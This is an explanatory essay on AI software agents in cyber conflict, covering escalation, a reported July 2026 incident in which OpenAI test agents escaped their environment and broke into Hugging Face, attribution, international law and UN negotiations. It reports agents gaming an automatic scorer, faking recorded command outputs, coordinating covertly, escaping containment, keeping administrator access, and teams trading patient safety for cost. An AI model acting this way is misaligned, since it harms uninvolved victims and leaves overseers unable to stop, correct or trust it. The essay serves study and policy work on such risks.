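The **danger of war** is the restraint on escalation that agents weaken least. A leader who orders an air strike faces the same risk of retaliation whether a person or an agent carried out the cyberattack that led to it. As long as agents cannot order physical attacks, an escalating exchange between them can stop when a leader has to decide whether to use physical force. This restraint would be weaker if leaders relied on AI systems like those that rarely recommended backing down in simulated nuclear crises.

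Operators can lose control of an agent more easily than of an attack they carry out themselves. Just Security's article attributes past restraint partly to operators who carefully limited the effects of attacks and could pause, redirect or abort them. An agent's harness can preserve some of this control by requiring human approval before the agent damages anything or enters a new network, but the agent might lose its connection to its operators during a crisis, when they most want to stop it.

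Secrecy still lets governments delay a response, but only if a person decides whether to retaliate. A president can pretend not to have noticed an attack, or accept a denial that nobody believes. If an agent has orders to retaliate automatically, the president loses those options before hearing about the attack. Agents that only defend their own networks don't take those options away.

The value of intelligence may do less to discourage sabotage as agents make networks easier to enter. A spy agency that spent three years getting into a ministry's network will hesitate to reveal itself by deleting files. If an agent could regain access within a week, the agency would have less to lose. The best-protected networks may still take so long to enter that spy agencies remain reluctant to risk their access.

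Communication between rivals depends on time and political relations. In 2013 the United States and Russia expanded their direct communications link to cover serious cyber incidents, but in 2024 the Kremlin said the hotline for defusing crises was not in use. Even a working line would help little if two agents finished their exchange before officials could talk. It would be more useful afterwards, when each government had to decide whether the damage to its networks was the start of a war.

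## What if an agent attacks without anyone having ordered it?

A government that finds an intruder in its networks can no longer assume that somebody ordered the intrusion. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents were responsible. The known damage was limited, and OpenAI could shut the agents down once it knew. If the victim had been a foreign ministry, its government might have spent those days preparing a response to an attack that no state had launched.

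The incident was a loss of control, meaning an agent acted against its operator's intent and nobody promptly stopped it. Experts disagree about whether it was an ordinary security failure or an early sign of agents that nobody will be able to recall.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Many agents kept working on these tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They left their test environment, reached the internet and reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

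The research groups METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

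According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about five a minute. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave messages for each other; an OpenAI team notices this and some forbidden internet use |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call let the test continue |
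| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service; it makes repairs and resumes testing two days later |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |
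| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI made the connection only after an alert about its own systems on 19 July. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

The outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or how much damage the agents did. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators could not run the main model themselves and relied on AI to read the transcripts.

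According to CNAS, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed in summer 2026 that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* explains that, in Anthropic's case, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, so it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

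### The official response

The response came mainly from American states and the US Congress. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan (2026), *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

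In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). California opened an investigation the same month and had served the company with a subpoena by 2 October. Duball also mentions reports of a federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

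These inquiries concern what one American company did to another. The two companies could talk directly and deal with the same police, so the incident does not show what would happen between hostile states.

### If the victim were a foreign ministry

Suppose a company is testing agents on espionage tasks, one of which is to find a document in a simulated ministry's email. When the agents fail to find it, they leave the test environment, discover a diplomat's password exposed online and use it to enter the email system of a real ministry in a neighbouring country. Like Claude in Anthropic's test, they may mistake the real ministry for part of the exercise. They copy 2,000 emails. The company's country and its neighbour are already in a dispute about troops near their border.

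Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and which state, if any, is responsible for it. The ministry's investigators correctly trace the intrusion to computers in the neighbouring country. They see a stolen password, stolen diplomatic correspondence and many intruders sharing tools, as they would expect from an intelligence service, so they wrongly conclude that the neighbouring government ordered the theft.

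If events followed the same timetable as in July, the ministry would announce the intrusion on the fifth day after it began. The neighbouring government would ask its intelligence services and truthfully deny involvement. The company would not recognise its role until the ninth day, so for four days the accused government would have no way to prove its denial. In that time, the ministry's government might retaliate or put its forces on alert.

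The company's admission might not settle the matter either. OpenAI gave outside investigators its agents' transcripts, but a ministry might distrust records from the country it suspected. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts that Greenblatt's team studied, agents had deliberately faked the recorded output of some of their commands. The investigators easily noticed these fakes, which were simple tests, and did not see the agents alter the underlying records. A suspicious government could still cite the fakes as a reason to doubt the company's account.

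After the incident, a government that ordered such a theft could also claim more plausibly that an agent had escaped from a test. Victims would invite more attacks if they always accepted this excuse, but they would sometimes punish a state for an accident if they never did.

Military and intelligence agencies could cause such accidents themselves. An agency that wanted to know what its software agents could do would have the same reason as OpenAI to test them without safeguards, and more reason to keep an escape secret. Governments can practise for the resulting confusion. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which a simulated US National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue agents.

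### Why groups of agents may behave worse than one

People in a group often leave a problem for somebody else to solve, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents do this too. The researchers gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

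In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated no one else, the average would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost target.

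Teams favoured savings more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the two weakest. But in a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or on one team task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave elsewhere.

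In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a harm they noticed outside their own part. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average. The difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The link was weaker in the news task, where it held consistently for only one model. The study covered only Anthropic's models.

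Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent the authority to fix any violations. In a cyber operation, that agent could check whose network the others were about to enter. Without it, one agent might find a password and another copy the files, each assuming someone else had checked the target.

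Sharing methods probably contributed more to the July attack than diffusion of responsibility, which explains why agents fail to stop a harm but not why they join in. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a foreign network. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 per cent (1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70). If a successful agent posts its method, the others no longer need to find one. In July, hundreds of agents were using one agent's technique within hours.

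OpenAI's training may have encouraged this. Models were taught to work together through an official tool, and when it was unavailable, some began to use improvised channels, which training then sometimes rewarded.

### Did the agents go rogue?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks "rogue" is the wrong word. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent did what it was asked, and "its way out of it was to cheat, basically". Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues in the same article that the word fits, even if the model had no malicious goals of its own, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

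The later investigation supports Woodward on motive, since the agents were mostly trying to beat an automatic scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But that will not much reassure a ministry that has lost its emails, and an agent that is only trying to get a better test score can still start a diplomatic crisis.

Other experts blamed the test's security. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard said it did not appear to be well contained or monitored.

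Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree that this was mainly a security failure and that known methods would have prevented it. They add that those methods will need to improve as agents do. They would rather put extra money into control (limiting and monitoring what agents can do) than into alignment (shaping what agents try to do). They also want AI companies to be liable for their agents' actions.

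They are cautiously optimistic, partly because the agents' behaviour became public while the harm was still small and the agents were bad at hiding their traces. OpenAI's early experiments also support their case for control. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold.

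But early warnings help only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July, and still let the tests continue or resume. Kapoor and Narayanan admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

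CNAS is more worried about agents that people cannot shut down. In CNAS's *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers write, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon" (quoted in Hermes 2026, *Guilty On Two Counts*). On this view, it is not very reassuring that the July agents were only cheating, because a company can correct its mistake after an agent cheats but not after it has lost the ability to turn the agent off.

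Kapoor and Narayanan reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They would identify particular harms, such as cyberattacks, and build defences against each. A well-defended power company is safer from an agent's attack, whether a state, a criminal or nobody ordered it.

Proposals aimed at AI companies do less about people who want to lose control of an agent on purpose. The essay *On the Loose* says its author has met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release self-sustaining agents. Better security at OpenAI would not stop someone who did this with an open-weight model, so defence would depend more on the potential victims.

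### Agents that overstep and agents that sustain themselves

These disagreements are partly about different kinds of agent. Some agents go beyond their task but still depend on their operator. Others, like the hard-to-remove military agent that Dubber and Lazar describe, would sustain themselves.

| | Agent that oversteps its task | Agent that sustains itself |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Comes from its operator | Bought or stolen by the agent |
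| How to stop it | The operator switches it off | Many owners have to find and remove copies |
| Public evidence by December 2026 | Incidents at several leading AI companies | No known case, though agents have shown some of the necessary skills |

The OpenAI agents belong in the first column. As *On the Loose* points out, they did not copy their model's parameters or look for replacement computers, so somebody could in principle have shut them down. OpenAI had stopped all use of the main model by 25 July.

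However, some of what the agents created remained after they were shut off. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material from the earlier attacks and used it to regain administrator access. A ministry that heard the agents were off would still have to search its own network for what they had left.

Following the researcher Dawn Song and her co-authors, *On the Loose* lists four abilities that a self-sustaining agent would need. It would have to act without human direction, adapt to new conditions, pay for its own resources and move between computing providers. The July agents showed the first two. They also used other people's accounts and computers as staging posts, but their model ran only on OpenAI's machines.

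Cost may limit how far such agents could spread. If a capable agent cost $10 an hour to run, each copy would have to earn or steal $240 a day, and 1,000 copies would together need $240,000 a day. *On the Loose* predicts that agents will drive down the price of ordinary online work, which could push some of them towards crime. Investigators could also trace the agents' payments and rented computers.

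An agent that nobody can call back would not necessarily do great harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research, grade loss of control by severity and persistence. An agent that earned its running costs by translating documents could persist for a long time but do little damage, while one that ran for a single afternoon could wreck a hospital's records. The July incident was fairly low on both measures.

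A self-sustaining agent would still be a harder problem for diplomats. In the ministry example, the neighbouring government could order the company to shut its agents down and let investigators inspect its records. If the agents had no owner and ran on rented machines in a dozen countries, no government could do this alone, and the government under suspicion might be a victim too.

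## Who is responsible for what a software agent does?

A state is legally responsible for the actions of a software agent that its military or intelligence service releases, even actions nobody ordered. Lawyers disagree about when unintended damage counts as a use of force. The victim also has to prove which state released the agent, which will probably get harder as more attackers use the same models.

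### Three questions after an attack

Suppose an agent shuts down a port's computers. Investigators identify the machine that sent its commands, a rented server abroad. They then learn that a group of hackers rented the server, which suggests that the group directed the agent. Whether a state is responsible for the attack depends on the group's relationship with that state, which even a perfect technical investigation may not reveal.

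*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) separates technical attribution, which is the investigators' work, from legal attribution, which is the decision that an act counts as a state's own. It also describes political attribution, a government's public accusation, which often rests on intelligence. An accusation alone does not entitle the victim state to take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, taken to make another state stop breaking the law. The victim can take countermeasures only against a state to which an unlawful act is legally attributable.

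### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators compare an attack's servers, malware, language and methods with those of earlier attacks. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that malware left behind can show that an attacker used AI. But if the agent wrote new code for each victim, the code may reveal more about the model than about the person who instructed it.

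Agents can also copy another group's habits. *Can AI-generated adversaries break TTP-based attribution?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were told to imitate five known hacking groups, including Russia's APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus, on simulated company and military networks. The agents did this well enough to make it significantly harder to attribute an attack from behaviour alone.

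If attackers can use agents to copy a group's methods, those methods become weaker evidence that the group carried out an attack. Suppose investigators initially put the chance that a particular group was responsible at 20 per cent. The attack matches the group's usual methods, which would happen 90 per cent of the time if the group was responsible and 5 per cent if someone else was. The match raises the chance that the group did it to 82 per cent (0.18 / 0.22). If other attackers use agents that match those methods half the time, the same evidence raises it only to 31 per cent (0.18 / 0.58).

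Investigators would then have to rely more on other evidence, such as payments, informants or the choice of victims. An unusual framework for organising an agent's work might also help identify a group, but a public one like CyberStrikeAI would not. The company that runs the model may have the best evidence, unless the attacker used an open-weight model.

### When a state answers for an agent

The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but states and courts widely treat their rules on attribution as binding custom. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, argues that a software agent is legally a tool, not a separate entity. The answer therefore depends on who used it:

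| Who released the agent | Does the state answer for it? |
|---|---|
| The state's military or intelligence service | Yes, even if the service exceeded its orders |
| A private company with legal authority to defend national networks | Yes, when it uses that authority, even if it goes too far |
| Hackers acting on the state's instructions | Yes, for what the instructions cover |
| Hackers whom the state only funds, shelters or encourages | No |
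| A company whose agent escapes from a test | Normally no |

The hardest cases involve hackers who have close ties to a government but no clear orders. Most lawyers still use the "effective control" test, which the International Court of Justice set in 1986. Under this test, a state is responsible only if it controls the particular operation from beginning to end and can stop it from succeeding. A minority prefers "overall control", a test from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which requires the state to support an organised armed group and help plan its activities in general. The second test would cover more covert sponsorship, but many hacker groups are too loosely organised for it to apply.

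Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent does something its users did not choose. Suppose a government tells hackers to copy a ministry's files, and their agent also deletes them. If the hackers had chosen to delete the files, they would have exceeded their instructions, and the state would not be responsible for the deletion. In this case, the agent exceeded the instructions even though the hackers followed them. The existing rules do not clearly settle this case, but a government that ordered the use of an unpredictable agent would have a weak case for denying responsibility.

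The victim normally has to provide the evidence. Chen and colleagues report that no single standard of proof applies, though the prevailing view is that a more severe response requires stronger evidence. The Chinese and European members of their group disagreed about evidence that a victim obtains illegally, for example by hacking the attacker's server to read an agent's instructions. The Chinese lawyers would not let a state base a public accusation or a response on such evidence, while the European lawyers would allow it if the accusation was correct and the state answered separately for the hacking. The European lawyers also think a state must at least stop an ongoing unlawful operation that uses computers on its territory, which would matter if a company's agent had escaped.

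### Sovereignty, intervention and force

Much of the debate about these rules draws on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study in which legal experts assess how international law applies to cyber operations. Haataja finds that autonomy raises few new legal questions because the law deals mainly with an operation's effects.

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory. Most states that have taken a position agree that a cyber operation can violate it, but they disagree about how much damage is necessary. France and Iran suggest that any unauthorised entry into their networks is enough, while New Zealand does not. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. An agent may pass through foreign companies' servers hundreds of times in one operation without changing anything, and each pass would violate the host country's sovereignty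 on the French view but not on the British one.

The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another in matters that the other may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Coercion requires intent, so a state does not break this rule if its agent disrupts another state's election office by accident. A state that releases an agent to coerce another government does break the rule, even if the agent uses a method the state did not expect.

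Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force. Many states apply it to cyber operations comparable in scale and effects to conventional weapons. Lawyers generally consider Stuxnet a use of force because it physically damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. Haataja imagines an "AI Stuxnet" that receives only a goal and works out its own method. If it did the same damage, the legal result would be the same. In Haataja's view, the state that deployed it would also be responsible for unintended damage in other countries if that damage was severe enough.

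Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that most commentators disagree with Haataja and require intent. Buchan agrees with Haataja that intent is not necessary, but would hold a state responsible only for effects that a reasonable state would have expected. One of Buchan's main examples is the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on an outdated map. China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", but did not specifically mention the ban on the use of force, so the case is only suggestive. More recent statements by Australia and New Zealand are better evidence, because they refer to the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of a cyber operation.

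### An automated counterattack

A state may use force in self-defence if it suffers an armed attack, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. Most states consider an armed attack more serious than an ordinary use of force, but the United States sets the same threshold for both.

Haataja applies these conditions to Chaos, an imaginary agent that protects state A's networks. State B attacks them, and blocking the traffic does not stop the attack. Chaos traces the attack to computers in state B and disables them without human approval.

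If Chaos only traces the attack, few states would object, since espionage is generally lawful. Disabling the computers would probably violate B's sovereignty, and causing serious physical damage would probably be a use of force. To justify such force as self-defence, Chaos would have to establish that B was legally responsible, that B's operation amounted to an armed attack, that no milder response would stop it, and that its own response was proportionate. Chaos may be unable to detect whether anyone has died, though it can count the computers that have failed.

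*Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* calls automated self-defence and countermeasures "highly problematic" for similar reasons. If Chaos struck the wrong country, state A might itself break the law, even if it sincerely believed it was acting in self-defence.

Some states also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. Suppose Chaos finds malware that would let B open A's dams. According to Haataja, a forceful response would be especially hard to justify if Chaos could delete the malware instead.

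### When an agent picks its own path in a war

Once states are at war, the law of armed conflict also limits how they may attack. Distinction means they may attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions require attackers to take practical steps to check targets and reduce civilian harm, including cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

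Suppose a commander sends an agent against an air-defence network. The agent gets in through a phone company, copies a password and shuts down a router to cover its tracks. Copying the password damages nothing and is probably not an "attack" in the legal sense. Shutting down the router may be one if it cuts off emergency calls for a whole city. Even if the router also carries military traffic and is a lawful target, somebody has to weigh the lost calls against the military advantage. The commander cannot do this before launching the agent if the agent chooses the router afterwards.

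The risk grows with each step. If an agent passes through 40 computers and judges each one's civilian importance correctly 98 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is about 55 per cent (1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55). The commander could reduce the risk by restricting the agent to certain networks, forbidding it to damage anything on the way and giving it an end date. Stuxnet had similar limits, including a date to stop spreading. But these limits also prevent the agent from improvising, and the ability to improvise is a main reason to use one.

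The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop of legal, military and technical experts. They warned that a commander acting in good faith may not be able to tell whether relying on an agent is reasonable, because current tests give only limited assurance.

The experts also discussed whether data counts as an "object". If it does, an agent cannot lawfully attack a civilian database. If not, the agent might lawfully erase a city's land records as long as the computers still worked, though other rules could protect some records.

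### Civilians who launch agents

In February 2022 Ukraine's government called for volunteers to join the IT Army, which attacked Russian websites and soon had about 300,000 subscribers on Telegram. Civilians who take part in such attacks risk losing their legal protection, because an enemy may lawfully attack civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities.

The International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance on this rule in 2009. Under the guidance, civilians lose their protection only if their act is likely to cause enough harm, is meant to help one side against the other, and causes the harm directly. An act causes harm directly if it does so in "one causal step" or as an integral part of a particular coordinated operation. People who finance or build weapons normally remain protected, even if the attack could not have happened without them.

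Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that a civilian who launches an autonomous agent may fail this test. Their example is a hacker who tells a group of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a Russian military logistics provider's network, then walks away. The agents choose the computers, methods and timing over the next hours or days, so the harm is many steps from the launch. The hacker's act also can't count as part of a group operation, because no other people are involved. Under the guidance, the hacker would be in the same category as a weapons scientist, despite having deliberately started an attack.

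Someone who lays a mine also walks away, yet the guidance counts laying it as direct participation. Saito and colleagues respond that the person laying a mine decides in advance what will set it off, whereas the agent makes the important decisions after launch. They propose a five-level scale for how much the civilian decides at launch. It runs from level 1, where the civilian sets the target, the method and every step, to level 5, where the civilian sets only an objective. They think the existing test works at levels 1 and 2, becomes contested at 3 and 4, and fails at 5.

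Their argument is strongest for an order such as "weaken the enemy's fuel supply". It is weaker for their own example, in which the hacker chose which organisation to attack and wanted to harm it. They place this example at level 5, but it seems close to level 4, where the civilian names a site and the agent chooses the computers. The choice of victim arguably matters most in determining whether somebody has joined a war.

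Most of the experts in the Lieber Institute report compared a hacker who launches an agent and walks away to a civilian who plants a bomb and stops participating in hostilities once it is in place. Under both this view and Saito and colleagues' reading of the current test, the enemy may not normally attack the hacker after the launch. The two views differ more in practice for someone who launches agents every week. The experts made an exception for people who are likely to repeat such acts, so this hacker might lose protection between launches. The hacker would keep that protection under Saito and colleagues' reading.

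### An agent that reaches a hospital abroad

Suppose states A and B are at war. A's cyber command releases an agent against the network that B's army uses to deliver ammunition. The agent finds a password that a maintenance company uses for both this network and the systems of a hospital in neutral state C. The agent shuts down the hospital's computers, and two patients die because doctors cannot see their records.

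A answers for the agent, because its cyber command is part of the state. It does not matter that nobody ordered an attack on the hospital. A did not break the rule of non-intervention, because it was not trying to coerce C. Most states with a public position would say that A violated C's sovereignty, since people died on C's territory. On the British view, C would have to rely on another rule, such as the ban on force, and there the readings differ:

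| Reading of the ban on force | Did A use force against C? |
|---|---|
| A must have intended to use force against C | No, because its target was B |
| A must have intended to use force against somebody | Yes, if it meant to use force against B |
| Intent is unnecessary, but a reasonable state must have expected the effects (Buchan) | Yes, if the spread was foreseeable |
| Intent is unnecessary and severe effects are enough (Haataja) | Yes, if the harm was severe enough |

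On Buchan's reading, A's responsibility depends largely on how it tested the agent. If A released the agent without being reasonably confident about where it could spread, almost any resulting damage was foreseeable. Even a thousand successful tests on a copy of B's network would not help A much if the copy left out the maintenance company. If A had tested such connections thoroughly and the spread depended on something no reasonable state would have expected, A might escape responsibility for a use of force on Buchan's reading, but not on Haataja's.

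Even if A used force, C could not automatically strike back. C would need to show that the deaths amounted to an armed attack and that force was necessary. If A shut the agent down as soon as C complained, C would find it hard to justify force. C could still demand compensation for damage that A had unlawfully caused.

The law of armed conflict raises the separate question of what A's commander could have expected and prevented. The deaths alone do not prove a violation. But if the commander knew that the agent could use suppliers' passwords and did nothing to keep it out of other customers' systems, A would struggle to show that it had taken proper precautions. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) points out that AI can now model how damage spreads between connected systems. If A had such a tool and did not use it, its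 claim that nobody could have foreseen the deaths would be weaker.

### Does autonomy leave a gap in responsibility?

The workshop experts disagreed about whether existing law is enough. Some argued that AI changes the scale of cyber operations but not the kinds of harm they cause, so the same rules can apply. Others thought agents were developing too quickly and unpredictably for anyone to be sure of this.

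For states, the first group has the better case. The law can hold a state responsible without finding a guilty person or treating the agent as one. On Buchan's reading, some accidents might fall outside the ban on force, but a state could still have violated the victim's sovereignty.

The gap is more serious for individuals. Dubber and Lazar summarise the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument that using autonomous weapons is wrong. Sparrow reasons that if no person can fairly be blamed for a killing, and the machine is not a moral agent, nobody is morally responsible for it. In the hospital case, the programmers did not choose the target, the commander did not foresee the deaths, and punishing the software would achieve nothing.

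One reply is to blame people for the decision to launch. A commander who releases a poorly tested agent has done something wrong even without knowing who will be hurt, just as someone who drives with faulty brakes has. This covers reckless launches, but not a careful launch that goes wrong in a way nobody could have expected. People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault, though they may be less willing to accept it when a government chose to use an autonomous weapon. Criminal law covers fewer cases still, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge and a reckless commander may have had neither.

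Buchan treats an agent that develops an ability to attack without its developer's approval as a future problem, though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders in July 2026. By Buchan's reasoning, a state that released such an agent without being reasonably confident about what the agent would do should still be responsible for any force that followed.

The largest gap for C may be in its evidence. Its investigators might find only an open-weight model, a stolen password and a rented server, all of which criminals could also have used. A's cyber command would have the agent's instructions and records, but C could not shift the burden of proof to A merely by showing that the attack came from A's territory.

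## What limits could states agree on and check?

States could most plausibly agree on which targets to leave alone and on how to approve, report and stop an operation. A ban on owning agents that can hack would be almost impossible to check, because a state can copy an agent in minutes and use the same one for defence. As of December 2026, no known international agreement dealt specifically with states' use of software agents in cyber operations. A few broader pledges cover it, but none provides for inspections.

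### How software agents fell between two UN discussions

An agent that attacks a power station's computers without waiting for approval could be discussed in UN talks on autonomous weapons or in those on cyber operations. Vignard found in 2017 that almost no experts took part in both, and that governments usually sent diplomats from different sections of their foreign ministries.

The weapons talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Delegates debated human control at length, and outside experts could attend. The cyber talks began with a Russian-sponsored resolution in 1998. From 2004 they took place in closed groups of 15 to 25 states. These groups agreed that international law applies in cyberspace and recommended norms of behaviour, but did not discuss meaningful human control.

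The United States made the same division in its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which excludes cyber systems. People familiar with the drafting told Vignard that this was a practical decision, since including cyber systems would have delayed an urgently needed policy on robots.

### The weapons talks in late 2026

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's expert group, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon joined with other technology into a working whole, which can pick out a target and attack it while no person steps in. A system can qualify even if it only damages objects.

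An agent that guides an armed drone is clearly part of such a system, but one that wrecks a turbine through a network would qualify only if its code counts as a weapon, which the draft leaves open. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, so a state that wants to exclude cyber operations can easily argue that they fall outside its scope.

Several of the draft's measures would suit software agents anyway. Under these measures, states should limit the types of targets a system can attack, how long it can run and how many attacks it can make alone. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure they can deactivate it in time or that it deactivates itself. The draft's limit on geographical area suits software agents less well, because an agent can cross several countries in a second. A list of permitted networks would be closer to what a commander needs.

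The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Before the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross had called the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but wanted to add a ban on systems that target people (*Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Governments remained far apart at a preparatory meeting the week after the report was adopted, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

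At the review conference in November, the treaty's members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed launching negotiations. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

### The new Global Mechanism

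The cyber talks now have a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism on information and communications technology (ICT). According to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*, the General Assembly adopted the resolution behind it without a vote on 1 December 2025. The forum is open to all UN members and works in five-year cycles, each ending with a review.

The previous UN working group had no mandate to discuss AI. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* argues that the new forum is flexible enough to include it. The forum's chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the first time the two subjects have shared a leader.

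Governments have started to raise the subject. Chile mentioned the automation of cyber operations in March, according to the United Nations' *First Organizational Session of the new Global Mechanism*. At the first full meeting in July, several countries described AI as a force multiplier that finds software flaws automatically and helps less capable attackers. But UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* also reports requests not to duplicate other UN discussions, such as those on AI governance. If each forum leaves software agents to the other, the gap that Vignard described will remain.

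The Mechanism's thematic group on emerging threats and critical infrastructure, which Australia and Egypt lead, is probably the best place to close this gap. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the first thematic meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

### What states and companies have already promised

In the best-known pledge, made in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This narrow pledge rules out an agent that launches missiles by itself, but not one that advises a president to launch or one that breaks into the other side's command network. The United States, Britain and France had used broader words in 2022, when they promised human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. That wording could cover some AI advice.

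Two declarations deal with military AI in general. The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) covers software agents, because it defines AI as machines performing tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, "whether digitally or as the smart software behind autonomous physical systems". Its supporters accept that they should be able to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". The Blueprint for Action, from a 2024 summit in Seoul, also calls for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Both documents are non-binding, and China did not endorse either of them.

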